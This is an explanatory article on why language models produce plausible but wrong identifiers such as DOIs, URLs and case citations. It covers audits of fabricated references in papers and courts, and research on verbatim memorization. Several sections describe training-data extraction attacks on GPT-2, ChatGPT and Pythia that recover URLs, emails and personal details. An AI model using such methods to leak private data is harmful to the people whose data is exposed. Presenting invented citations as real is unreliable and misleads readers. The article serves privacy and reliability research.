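# Why language models reconstruct plausible identifiers instead of recalling exact ones

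## What identifiers are and how a language model writes one

An identifier is a string of characters that points to one item and fails if a single character is wrong. Examples include web addresses (URLs), the DOIs that publishers attach to journal articles, the citations lawyers use for court decisions, and the codes biomedical databases give to symptoms and genes. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write any of these. The string is sometimes exactly right, but sometimes it has the right format and a believable beginning and leads nowhere or to a different item.

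A language model can produce an identifier by recall or by reconstruction. In recall, it outputs an identifier encoded in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reconstruction, it builds the identifier from the format and from fragments and associations it has learned, and the result may be right or wrong. A reader usually cannot tell from the output alone which process produced it.

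### Four identifiers, part by part

Most identifiers mix parts that follow a rule with parts that a writer simply has to know.

A URL opens with a protocol (almost always https) and the name of a site, then gives a path to one page. Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), an article from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit that publishes court records, has the path `/2026/11/17/check-ai-legal-work/`. The date follows the site's own rule. The last part uses four of the title's ten words, but the title doesn't determine which four, and `how-to-check-ais-legal-work` would have been just as sensible. A path can also include words that aren't in the title. The path of Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a profile in the *ABA Journal*, ends in `meet-legal-ai-researcher-damien-charlotin`, although the headline doesn't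 contain the researcher's name.

A DOI (digital object identifier) consists of a prefix that begins with "10." and belongs to a publisher, a slash, and a suffix that the publisher chooses. In May 2026 Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* with the DOI `10.1016/S0140-6736(26)00603-3`. The prefix is Elsevier's. `0140-6736` is the journal's standard serial number, `26` is the year, and the final `3` is a check digit calculated from the rest. Someone who had seen a few other *Lancet* DOIs could write everything up to the closing bracket, but not the five digits `00603`, because only the publisher's records connect them to this letter.

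US case citations give a volume, a reporter (the series of books that prints the opinions) and a page. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The decision's citation is 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, which means volume 678 of the Federal Supplement, third series, page 443. The reporter follows from the court and the period. The date narrows down the volume, because volumes come out in order. The page depends on the length of the earlier opinions in the volume, and a volume runs to more than a thousand pages.

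The Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs of disease, lists ataxia (loss of coordination) as HP:0001251. Every code in it has the same format of letters, a colon and seven digits, but the digits here are unrelated to the word "ataxia". The code is therefore an arbitrary identifier, which nobody can work out from the item's name. A meaningful identifier resembles the name, as the gene symbol TP53 does for tumor protein p53. URL paths like those above fall somewhere in between, which may be why people also try to guess them.

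### Tokens and decoding

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word fragment or a few digits. A common English word is usually one token, but a DOI is split into many, which may not line up with its meaningful parts. Some models write numbers one digit at a time. Others use groups of up to three digits, so `00603` may become `006` and `03`.

At each step the model takes in all the text so far, including what it has just written, and computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

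p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is a setting called temperature, and lower values concentrate the probability on the most probable tokens. A decoding rule then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the computation runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Suppose three digits could come next in a code, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at *T* = 1. Greedy decoding always chooses the first digit. Sampling chooses it 60% of the time, or 78% if the user lowers the temperature to 0.5. Neither rule adds information about the item, so if the correct digit is the one at 0.3, greedy decoding never chooses it and lowering the temperature makes sampling choose it less often.

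Greedy decoding can also miss the string with the highest probability under the model. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, the best continuation after A has probability 0.5, and the best after B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a string with probability 0.30, although the best string starting with B has probability 0.36.

A language model uses the same operation to write the fixed prefix of a DOI and the digits specific to one article. Nothing in that operation requires the model to stop where the rule-based part ends.

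A model without search has only its parameters to draw on, but if a search tool has placed the right page in the input, the model can copy the identifier from there, token by token. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gives an idea of how well this works. It reports an experiment in which models chose citations from paper records in their input. In the first round, at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the records. The rate was 1.12% for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.36% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models.

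Models fabricate references much more often without search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports that between 10.2% and 98.4% of references were fabricated, depending on the model. The five newest models, all from 2026, made up the reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every bibliographic detail right in only 31.8%. The tasks with and without search also differed, so copying can't explain the whole gap, but it very probably explains most of it. Tools that search a database still make mistakes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites a 2025 error rate of 17 to 33% for commercial legal research tools that query case law before answering, though that rate also includes false or unsupported statements about real cases.

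In a 2023 experiment, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, wrote short literature reviews and invented 55% of the works it cited. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to two flagship models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that fabricated citations were now rare, though some other models still produce them. This is compatible with the biomedical figures, because that test included small open-weight models and required complete bibliographic details, whereas a model writing a literature review can choose what to cite and may keep to well-known works.

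### The arithmetic of exactness

The probability of writing a whole string correctly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken on the condition that all the earlier ones were right:

P(string) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model has a 0.95 probability of getting each token right, the probability P of getting a whole twelve-token identifier right is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so it gets nearly half of these identifiers wrong. At 0.99 per token, it gets about 89% of them right. To get 99% right, it needs about 0.9992 per token.

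| Probability per token | 4 tokens | 12 tokens | 24 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

(For sampling, these are the chances on a single attempt. Greedy decoding gives the same string every time, so there the per-token figure has to mean how often, over many identifiers, the top-ranked token is the correct one.)

Assuming that every token is equally likely to be right overstates the chance of getting the whole identifier right for a given average probability. The opening of the *Lancet* DOI recurs in every DOI of that type that the journal issued in 2026, so a model could get each of its tokens right with a probability close to 1. But a model with no information about the five-digit item number has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting it right, however the digits are split into tokens. In a milder case, with ten tokens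 at 0.999 and two at 0.1, the average is 0.85, but the whole string comes out right only about 1% of the time.

Prose is easier to get right than an identifier because many different strings are acceptable. "The judge sanctioned two lawyers" and "the court penalized both attorneys" report the same event, and the chance of writing an acceptable sentence is the sum of the chances of all the acceptable wordings. After an unexpected word, the model can still adjust the rest of the sentence to fit. An identifier has only one acceptable string, or very few (DOIs ignore capitalization, and some sites redirect old addresses), and later digits can't correct an earlier wrong one.

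### Correct, misassigned and fabricated

The correct code for ataxia is HP:0001251. HP:0001252 looks just as good and is also a real code, but it stands for hypotonia, or low muscle tone. Using it for ataxia would make it a misassigned identifier, which is a real identifier attached to the wrong item. A fabricated identifier is well formed but points to nothing. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) give the example `10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012`, from an AI-generated reference to the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. It begins like the journal's real DOIs but doesn't correspond to any publication.

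A wrong digit can produce either the identifier of something else or one that belongs to nothing, depending partly on how many of the possible identifiers are in use. Ontology codes often run in sequence, so a slightly wrong code tends to belong to another sign of disease. The suffix of that invented DOI has twelve digits arranged like a date and time, and most such strings belong to no article.

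The difference matters to anyone checking. A fabricated identifier fails as soon as someone looks it up. A misassigned one opens a real record, and the error shows only when the checker compares that record with the item in question. (A correct citation to a case that does not support the lawyer's argument is a different fault again, since there the identifier has done its job.)

A reference can name a real work but give the wrong identifier. Naddaf and Quill describe a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were to works that did not exist. Of the references to real works, 45% contained errors, often an incorrect or invalid DOI. An invented paper can also carry the working DOI of an unrelated paper. Most large counts include only invented works, not real papers with bad identifiers.

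### How many reach journals and courts

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. Some titles had always been unmatched because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the increase over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Carrying these rates forward to December, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025. They regard this as a lower bound because a real title with a wrong DOI passes their test.

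In the *Lancet* letter, Topaz and colleagues started by retrieving the record for each reference's DOI or PubMed number. They compared it with the printed reference and searched for the title if the two disagreed. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

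Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their estimates for it differ widely. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled from it have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* letter reports 51.3 per 10,000 at the end of 2025. Part of the gap is probably due to Topaz and colleagues excluding some 28 million references that they could not verify through an identifier, which may well have included made-up references with dead DOIs. They also filtered strictly to avoid false positives. The larger estimate, however, assumes that the baseline did not change. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a lower bound, and the true number could be many times higher.

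Neither audit shows that a language model wrote any particular reference. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, point out that paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate manipulation could also explain the *Lancet* data. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, complained in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter gives too little detail about its AI-assisted method. The rise itself is hard to doubt, because the two audits used quite different methods and both found a steep increase from mid-2024.

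The usual source for courts is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept since April 2025. Robert reported on November 23, 2026 that it held 2,334 cases, up from the roughly 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported the previous December. According to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, and most of the others involve people representing themselves. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, typically a fake citation but sometimes other invented content. The database therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

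The number of court cases has been falling lately. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, counted only through late November. Cases that come to light late could still raise the figures for the earlier quarters. According to Robert, Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline.

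## Verbatim memorization and what extraction attacks recover

A model can recall an identifier only if training has left the exact string in its parameters. Most of the evidence that this happens comes from privacy researchers, who worried that models might reveal phone numbers and passwords. They tried to make models output memorized training text, which they call extraction. They paid special attention to random-looking strings, because a model is very unlikely to output one correctly without having memorized it. Their experiments therefore also help us understand URLs and DOIs.

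### What counts as memorized

Verbatim memorization means that a model has encoded a specific training sequence and gives it unusually high probability. Researchers test for it in several ways, and a survey of the field, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024), found no universally accepted definition.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, call a string *s* extractable from a model *f* if there is some prompt *c* after which *s* is the most probable continuation of its length:

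s = argmax f(s′ | c), taken over all strings s′ as long as s

Nobody can check every possible continuation of a prompt, so in practice an ordinary decoding rule replaces the maximum. The definition would also make any string extractable if the prompt could contain the string and ask the model to repeat it, so the researchers used only short prompts.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" defines an extractable string as *k*-eidetic memorized if it occurs in at most *k* training documents. Because *k* counts documents rather than occurrences, a code repeated 300 times on a single web page still has *k* = 1.

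In a more direct test, called discoverable extraction, a researcher who has the training data splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part, and checks whether its continuation matches the second part token for token. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reserve "extractable" for training text that an outsider without the training data can recover. Someone who asks for a DOI is in the outsider's position, with a title and perhaps an author, but not the fifty tokens that came before the DOI in some bibliography.

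The survey also covers looser definitions. Approximate memorization counts near copies, but a nearly correct identifier is useless. Entity-level memorization means that when a model is given some of the names or numbers from a training passage, it outputs another from the same passage, regardless of wording. This is the closest definition to recalling an identifier, but most extraction research looks for verbatim text.

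### Planted numbers

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured memorization by planting random strings, called canaries, in the training data. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on it. Like an arbitrary identifier, the number can't be worked out from anything else in the data. The trained network gave the planted number a higher probability in that sentence than any of the other one billion nine-digit numbers.

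Their measure, exposure, turns this rank into bits:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Here |R| is the number of strings the researchers could have planted. For nine digits, the maximum exposure is about 30 bits, and a number the network never saw typically has an exposure of about 1 bit. A seven-digit ontology code has ten million possible values, so its maximum exposure is about 23 bits. If the correct code ranked thousandth, its exposure would be about 13 bits. That is far better than chance, but a model that output its top-ranked code would still get the code wrong.

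The most likely wrong answers in the nine-digit experiment were 281265117 and 281265011, each one digit off. Based on the published scores, the planted number was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up. The network's most probable first digit was 0, but the planted number begins with 2, so greedy decoding would have missed it.

The number of copies needed for memorization varied widely between models. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a single copy made a planted number about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four copies were enough for complete memorization. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, was trained on billions of word sequences. After 10,000 copies, a random phrase had an exposure of only 10, which put it in the top thousandth of possible phrases but still far from extractable. The effect of a given number of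 copies therefore depends on the size of the training set and the number of times the model went through it.

Researchers still use exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (October 2026) plants secret codes in fine-tuning data, which is used to adapt a finished model to a task. Comparing the model's probability for a planted code with its probabilities for other codes can detect weak memorization even if the model never writes the code.

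### Web addresses in GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Canaries are artificial, so the 2020 study looked for memorized strings that occurred naturally in the training data. It targeted GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. The researchers generated 600,000 samples and ranked them by signs of memorization, such as a much higher probability under GPT-2 than under a smaller model. They inspected 1,800 of the samples and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 contained memorized text.

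Fifty of the 604 samples contained URLs that opened live pages, and many of these URLs included random numbers or encoded strings. Another 35 samples contained random-looking material such as UUIDs, which are 128-bit codes that software generates to label things. One of the UUIDs appeared in only one training document.

The study lists nine random strings that each occurred in a single document, but GPT-2 was exposed to each of them many times during training. Even the least repeated string occurred ten times in its document, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the full dataset about twelve times, which makes roughly 120 exposures to that string.

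To find out how much repetition memorization required, Carlini and colleagues used a page that listed Reddit links, some of them many times. Each link contained a six-character code followed by words from the discussion's title. The researchers prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the links' shared opening and drew 10,000 continuations from each. If a link didn't appear, they added its six-character code to the prompt and used a more thorough search.

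| Occurrences of the URL | 1.5 billion parameters | 345 million | 117 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | yes | yes | with code |
| 113 | yes | yes | no |
| 76 | yes | with code | no |
| 72 | yes | no | no |
| 64 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | no |
| 51 (two URLs) | yes | with code | no |
| 35 | yes | with code | no |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 17 (two URLs) | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no |

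The largest model produced every URL that occurred at least 33 times, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. It was trained for twelve passes through the data, so its threshold was between about 200 and 400 encounters. Repetition doesn't explain everything, since the middle model missed a URL with 72 occurrences but produced one with 56. It also completed several URLs only after receiving the code, which suggests the arbitrary characters were the hard part, although the better search may have helped too.

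A "yes" in the table also requires only one match in 10,000 attempts. A URL that the model produces once in 5,000 attempts on average would get a "yes" about 86% of the time, but someone who asked once would almost never see it.

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. OpenAI keeps that model's training data secret, so the researchers compared its output with nine terabytes of text from public datasets. They spent $200 querying the model and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages verbatim. These included bibliographic data from hundreds of papers, an exact bitcoin address and valid URLs containing random character strings. The model is very unlikely to have produced those URLs by chance, because even six characters drawn from the 26 letters and ten digits have about 2.2 billion possible values.

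The same team searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for personal details, including phone numbers, email addresses and URLs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain such details, 85.8% contained real ones. The model presumably made up some of the details in the rest, though a few may have been real but missing from the comparison text.

### Repetition, size and preceding text

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how extraction rates vary with model size, the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data, and prompt length. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from its 800-gigabyte training set, the Pile. They counted a passage as extracted only if greedy decoding reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. The extraction rate rose log-linearly with each factor,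 which means that multiplying the factor by a fixed amount adds a fixed number of percentage points to the rate.

A model with ten times as many parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages, and this relationship held almost exactly across the four model sizes. Larger models' better prediction of unseen text explained only a small part of the increase. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on other data completed about 6%.

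To measure the effect of repetition, the researchers compared groups of passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, and the rate then rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. Given 150 tokens of preceding text, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of the passages with 100 copies.

The amount of preceding text mattered just as much. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, a gain of about ten percentage points each time the context doubled. A question about an identifier is usually shorter than 50 tokens, and its wording seldom matches the text that surrounded the identifier in training.

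These percentages don't measure how much of the Pile the models memorized, because the researchers deliberately picked many heavily repeated passages. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced the end of 7%, and the smallest model reproduced the end of 4%. The test also differs from writing an identifier. It requires fifty tokens, which is longer than most identifiers, but many tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict.

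The slopes don't apply consistently to other model families either. In T5, which learns by filling in missing words, memorization varied irregularly with repetition, and the 3-billion-parameter version memorized only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies. OPT was trained on data that overlapped with the Pile but had fewer duplicates, and even its 66-billion-parameter version memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Removing duplicates seems to reduce memorization. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, a model trained on a deduplicated version memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for a model trained without deduplication.

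*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) again found that memorization grows log-linearly with repetition and model size, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. It also found that when passages had few copies in the training data, models memorized structurally complex ones less often than simple ones.

The best causal evidence comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of models built to provide it. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and randomly assigned each inserted text between 0 and 256 copies in the training data. Some of these texts were invented biographies, each with its own UUID. The larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a text. The researchers also trained both sizes on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens with the same inserted texts, and memorization was weaker with the larger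 training set. This dilution probably also explains much of the Smart Compose result.

Memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. When they appeared only in the first quarter, the finished 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed memorization of them. Texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout training.

The result in *Hubble* most relevant to identifiers is that recall depended on the prompt. Given most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when its training data contained just 16 copies, though in some versions of the test it only had to choose from a list. Given the name alone, it did much worse. Wei and colleagues also found that UUIDs, email addresses and occupations behaved differently from other details,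 so a model may memorize one fact from a document and miss another. Training on reworded biographies instead of exact copies improved the larger model's answers to name-only prompts when there were many versions. An identifier that appears in varied sentences may therefore be easier to recall than one that always appears in the same boilerplate.

### Allowing more than one attempt

A test with greedy decoding gives a yes or a no, although most people use models that sample their output. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how many attempts it takes to get the training text. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p_z, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. To reach a chance of *p*, someone needs

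n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

A researcher can find p_z without drawing any samples by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. In one example, the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, another family trained on the Pile, got the first 36 tokens of a memorized passage right. The next correct token was its second choice, so greedy decoding took the wrong one and never returned to the original text. Sampling had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the entire passage. By the formula, four attempts give a better than even chance of success, and 14 give a 90% chance.

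Hayes and colleagues tested two Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 3.07% from the 12-billion-parameter one. With enough sampling, the rates reached 9.04% and 16.07%. Chance explains very little of this extraction, because the smaller model almost never produced emails from a collection outside its training data, even after hundreds of thousands of attempts. For phone numbers that occurred repeatedly in the Pile, the advantage of repeated sampling over greedy decoding grew with the number of copies.

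An attacker can make many attempts, but these help little when someone needs a DOI, because fourteen attempts may produce several different strings and the user has to look them up to find the right one. With only a few attempts, sampling can do worse than greedy decoding. For the smaller Pythia model, it took more than 17 samples per email before the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction reached the greedy rate.

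*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Using more steps made the models more likely to reproduce training text exactly. In a comparable test, however, they leaked less personal information than left-to-right models.

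Summarizing earlier research, Luo and colleagues report that probabilistic extraction also reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models, and that Ahmed and colleagues extracted substantial near-verbatim portions of books from deployed systems. These results are good evidence that models can store a lot of exact text, but weaker evidence about identifiers, because a nearly correct page still counts as a success and each sentence helps the model predict the next.

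### Finding a string and asking for one

The planted numbers, UUIDs and URLs show that language models can memorize exact random-looking strings, so a wrong DOI does not mean that models cannot store DOIs. But an attacker usually accepts any memorized string, whereas a person writing a reference needs the identifier of one particular article. The 50 working URLs from GPT-2 came from 600,000 samples, and that count excludes any dead URLs in those samples.

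Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on 1,000 passages that each occurred only once in its training data. Their best method generated 20 candidates for each passage, and the top-ranked candidate was exactly right 50.7% of the time. This rate can't be generalized to all text that a model sees once, because the passages came from a benchmark assembled for extraction contests and the model received the 50 tokens that preceded each answer in the training data. The 2022 study of GPT-Neo concluded that models of this size rarely memorize text that occurs only once.

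Small changes to the prompt can also keep a model from reproducing a memorized string. With greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π, but it produced 799 when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, measured this sensitivity in Pythia by deleting, inserting, replacing and shuffling tokens in the preceding text. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the original. Scores fell by about 0.6 for memorized passages but by only 0.01 for other passages, partly because those scores were already low.

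Nasr and colleagues showed that extraction can recover text that a model rarely reproduces under ordinary prompting. They took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already produced verbatim and gave it the text before the last 50 tokens of each, and it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. A related GPT-3.5 model that wasn't trained for conversation completed 75% of the same passages, so the chat training probably changed how the model responded to the prompt without erasing the text. The test used only passages that ChatGPT was known to have memorized, so neither figure is a success rate for ordinary questions.

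## Telling memorization from prediction

A correct identifier doesn't prove that a model memorized it. A model that has seen the web addresses of enough encyclopedia articles can write the address of an article it never encountered. To show that a model memorized a string, researchers need to know how likely it would have been to produce the string without seeing it in training. They can train other models without the string, or test the same model on similar strings that it never saw.

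### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the counterfactual memorization of a training example *x* as the expected performance on *x* of models trained with it, minus the expected performance of models trained without it:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A(S)* is a model trained on that subset, and *M* measures how well the model does on *x*. *E* is the average over many subsets and training runs.

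Two invented cases apply this to identifiers. Let *M* be the probability that a model writes the whole identifier correctly when given the item's name. In the first case, a DOI suffix appears in one document. *M* is 0.60 for models trained with that document and 0.02 for models trained without it, so the memorization is 0.58. In the second case, the URL of an encyclopedia article repeats its title in the path. *M* is 0.95 with the page and 0.93 without it, so the memorization is 0.02. Models get the URL right more often than the DOI, but they can usually predict it from the title without having seen the page.

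A low memorization score can also mean that the models didn't learn the string. If models average 0.03 on a random code when trained with its document and 0.02 when trained without it, its memorization score is 0.01, much like the URL's, but nearly every attempt at the code is wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires the two averages as well as their difference.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. Each model had about 112 million parameters and made 60 passes over a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document and about 300 did not. The researchers needed this many models because single training runs are noisy. The ranking of documents by memorization varied between small groups of models but was already fairly stable between groups of 96.

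Their *M* was per-token accuracy, the share of tokens a model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. Unusual text scored highest. Among the news articles, a report in capital letters scored 0.65 and a recipe 0.58. An article about a student's suspension scored 0.28, and two articles about stock options that shared a template scored about 0.04 each.

Pages from a website about US zip codes also scored very low, because they share a template too. These scores don't show that the models failed to memorize the codes. If a five-token code is the only arbitrary part of a 500-token page, memorizing it perfectly can raise the page's accuracy by at most 0.01. Anyone studying identifiers therefore has to score the identifier's tokens separately.

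The models were tiny by today's standards, and developers of large models rarely go through their data close to 60 times. Memorization grew with every additional pass, so the scores are a poor guide to how much a current model memorizes. The *Hubble* models allow a similar comparison at a larger scale because the numbers of copies were assigned randomly. *TRAP* (2026) describes a design that needs only two models, trained with the same recipe on complementary halves of the data. The difference between them is an unbiased but noisy estimate of counterfactual memorization.

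### When other copies remain

Suppose the DOI of a famous paper appears in 2,000 documents and a model gets it right 99% of the time. If the developers remove one document and retrain the model, 1,999 copies remain and its accuracy stays at 99%. Each document's counterfactual memorization is therefore about zero, even though the model can only have learned the DOI's arbitrary digits from its training data.

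Training on random subsets doesn't solve this. If a DOI occurs in 20 documents and each model is trained on a quarter of the data, then on average a model that missed one of these documents was still trained on nearly five of the other 19. The chance that it was trained on none of them is 0.75¹⁹, or about 0.4%.

The same pattern appears in real data. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorization. They designed their measure to filter out common text, so a negative correlation is expected. In the extraction experiments, by contrast, memorization increased with the number of copies.

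Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both effects in one experiment. They trained 1,000 versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on random halves of a set of questions and answers. In the full set, 1,000 questions appeared once and another 100 appeared five times, once with the true answer and four times with one token of it replaced at random. Leaving out a record increased the model's error on it by 1.41 if the record was unique, but by only 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. Yet the models' answers to the repeated questions were much closer to the originals, with an average overlap score of 0.36 out of 1, compared with 0.07 for the unique questions.

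Counterfactual memorization therefore measures how much a model depends on a single document, which is useful for privacy, for instance when someone's phone number appears on only one page. A repeated string can score near zero whether or not the model can recall it. To find out if it can, researchers have to remove every document that contains the string. The famous DOI would then score close to 0.99.

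In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language, including either all copies of a given string or none. When they counted a string as memorized once the model's error on it reached a fixed level, the model memorized the most frequent of three strings first, after 6 passes, and the other two after 10 and 12. When they instead compared the model with models that had never seen the string, the order reversed. The frequent strings followed common rules of the language, so the model could learn to predict them from other strings. This reversal shouldn't apply to the arbitrary digits of a DOI, which follow no such rules, but it may well apply to URL paths.

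Ghosh and colleagues also propose a stricter baseline, which they call contextual memorization. A model trained without a string first gets better at predicting it as it learns the language, then gets worse as it overfits to other strings. They count the string as memorized only if a model trained with it predicts it better than the model trained without it ever did.

Deleting every exact copy of a passage from web data can leave near-duplicates behind. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token passages whose second half a model completed exactly, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers checked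 a random selection of these and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data. When they deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed only about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy experiment with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Many of the passages the model had memorized were software licenses and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in slightly different versions.

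*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a related experiment with 177 email addresses that models had memorized after further training on overlapping text. When the researchers removed text containing the names in those addresses and repeated that stage of training, only 10 were still memorized. An address like firstname.lastname@gmail.com consists mostly of a name, so other text about the person can help a model write it. The digits of a DOI are arbitrary, so other text about the paper helps with them only if it includes the DOI.

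### Comparing training text with unseen text

Retraining a large model to test a few strings is rarely affordable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, instead compare training text with similar text that the same model never saw. The model can't have memorized the unseen text, so its performance there shows how far prediction alone can get. For text sampled from a large collection, this matched comparison has five steps:

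1. Choose the strings to test and a number *N* of control strings. They should share the same source, format and length, but the controls must come from outside the training data, for example because they are newer than the model.
2. Use the same kind of prompt, the same decoding rule and the same score for all of them. The score can be the probability that the model gives to the string after the text that originally preceded it.
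3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, which is the chance of claiming memorization for an unseen string.
4. Calculate a conformal p-value for each tested string *s*. It depends only on how *s* ranks among the controls: p̂(s) = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as *s*) / (N + 1).
5. Claim memorization if p̂(s) is no greater than α. Otherwise make no claim.

Suppose there are 999 controls and α is 1%. If three controls score at least as high as the tested string, its p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.004, and the researchers can claim memorization. If 30 controls do, the p-value is 0.031, which is too high to support the claim.

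The test works because an unseen string that resembles the controls is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, where the p-value is at most 0.01. A stricter test needs more controls, since 999 can't support a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The rate also applies to each string separately, so testing 5,000 unseen strings at 0.1% would produce about five false positives on average.

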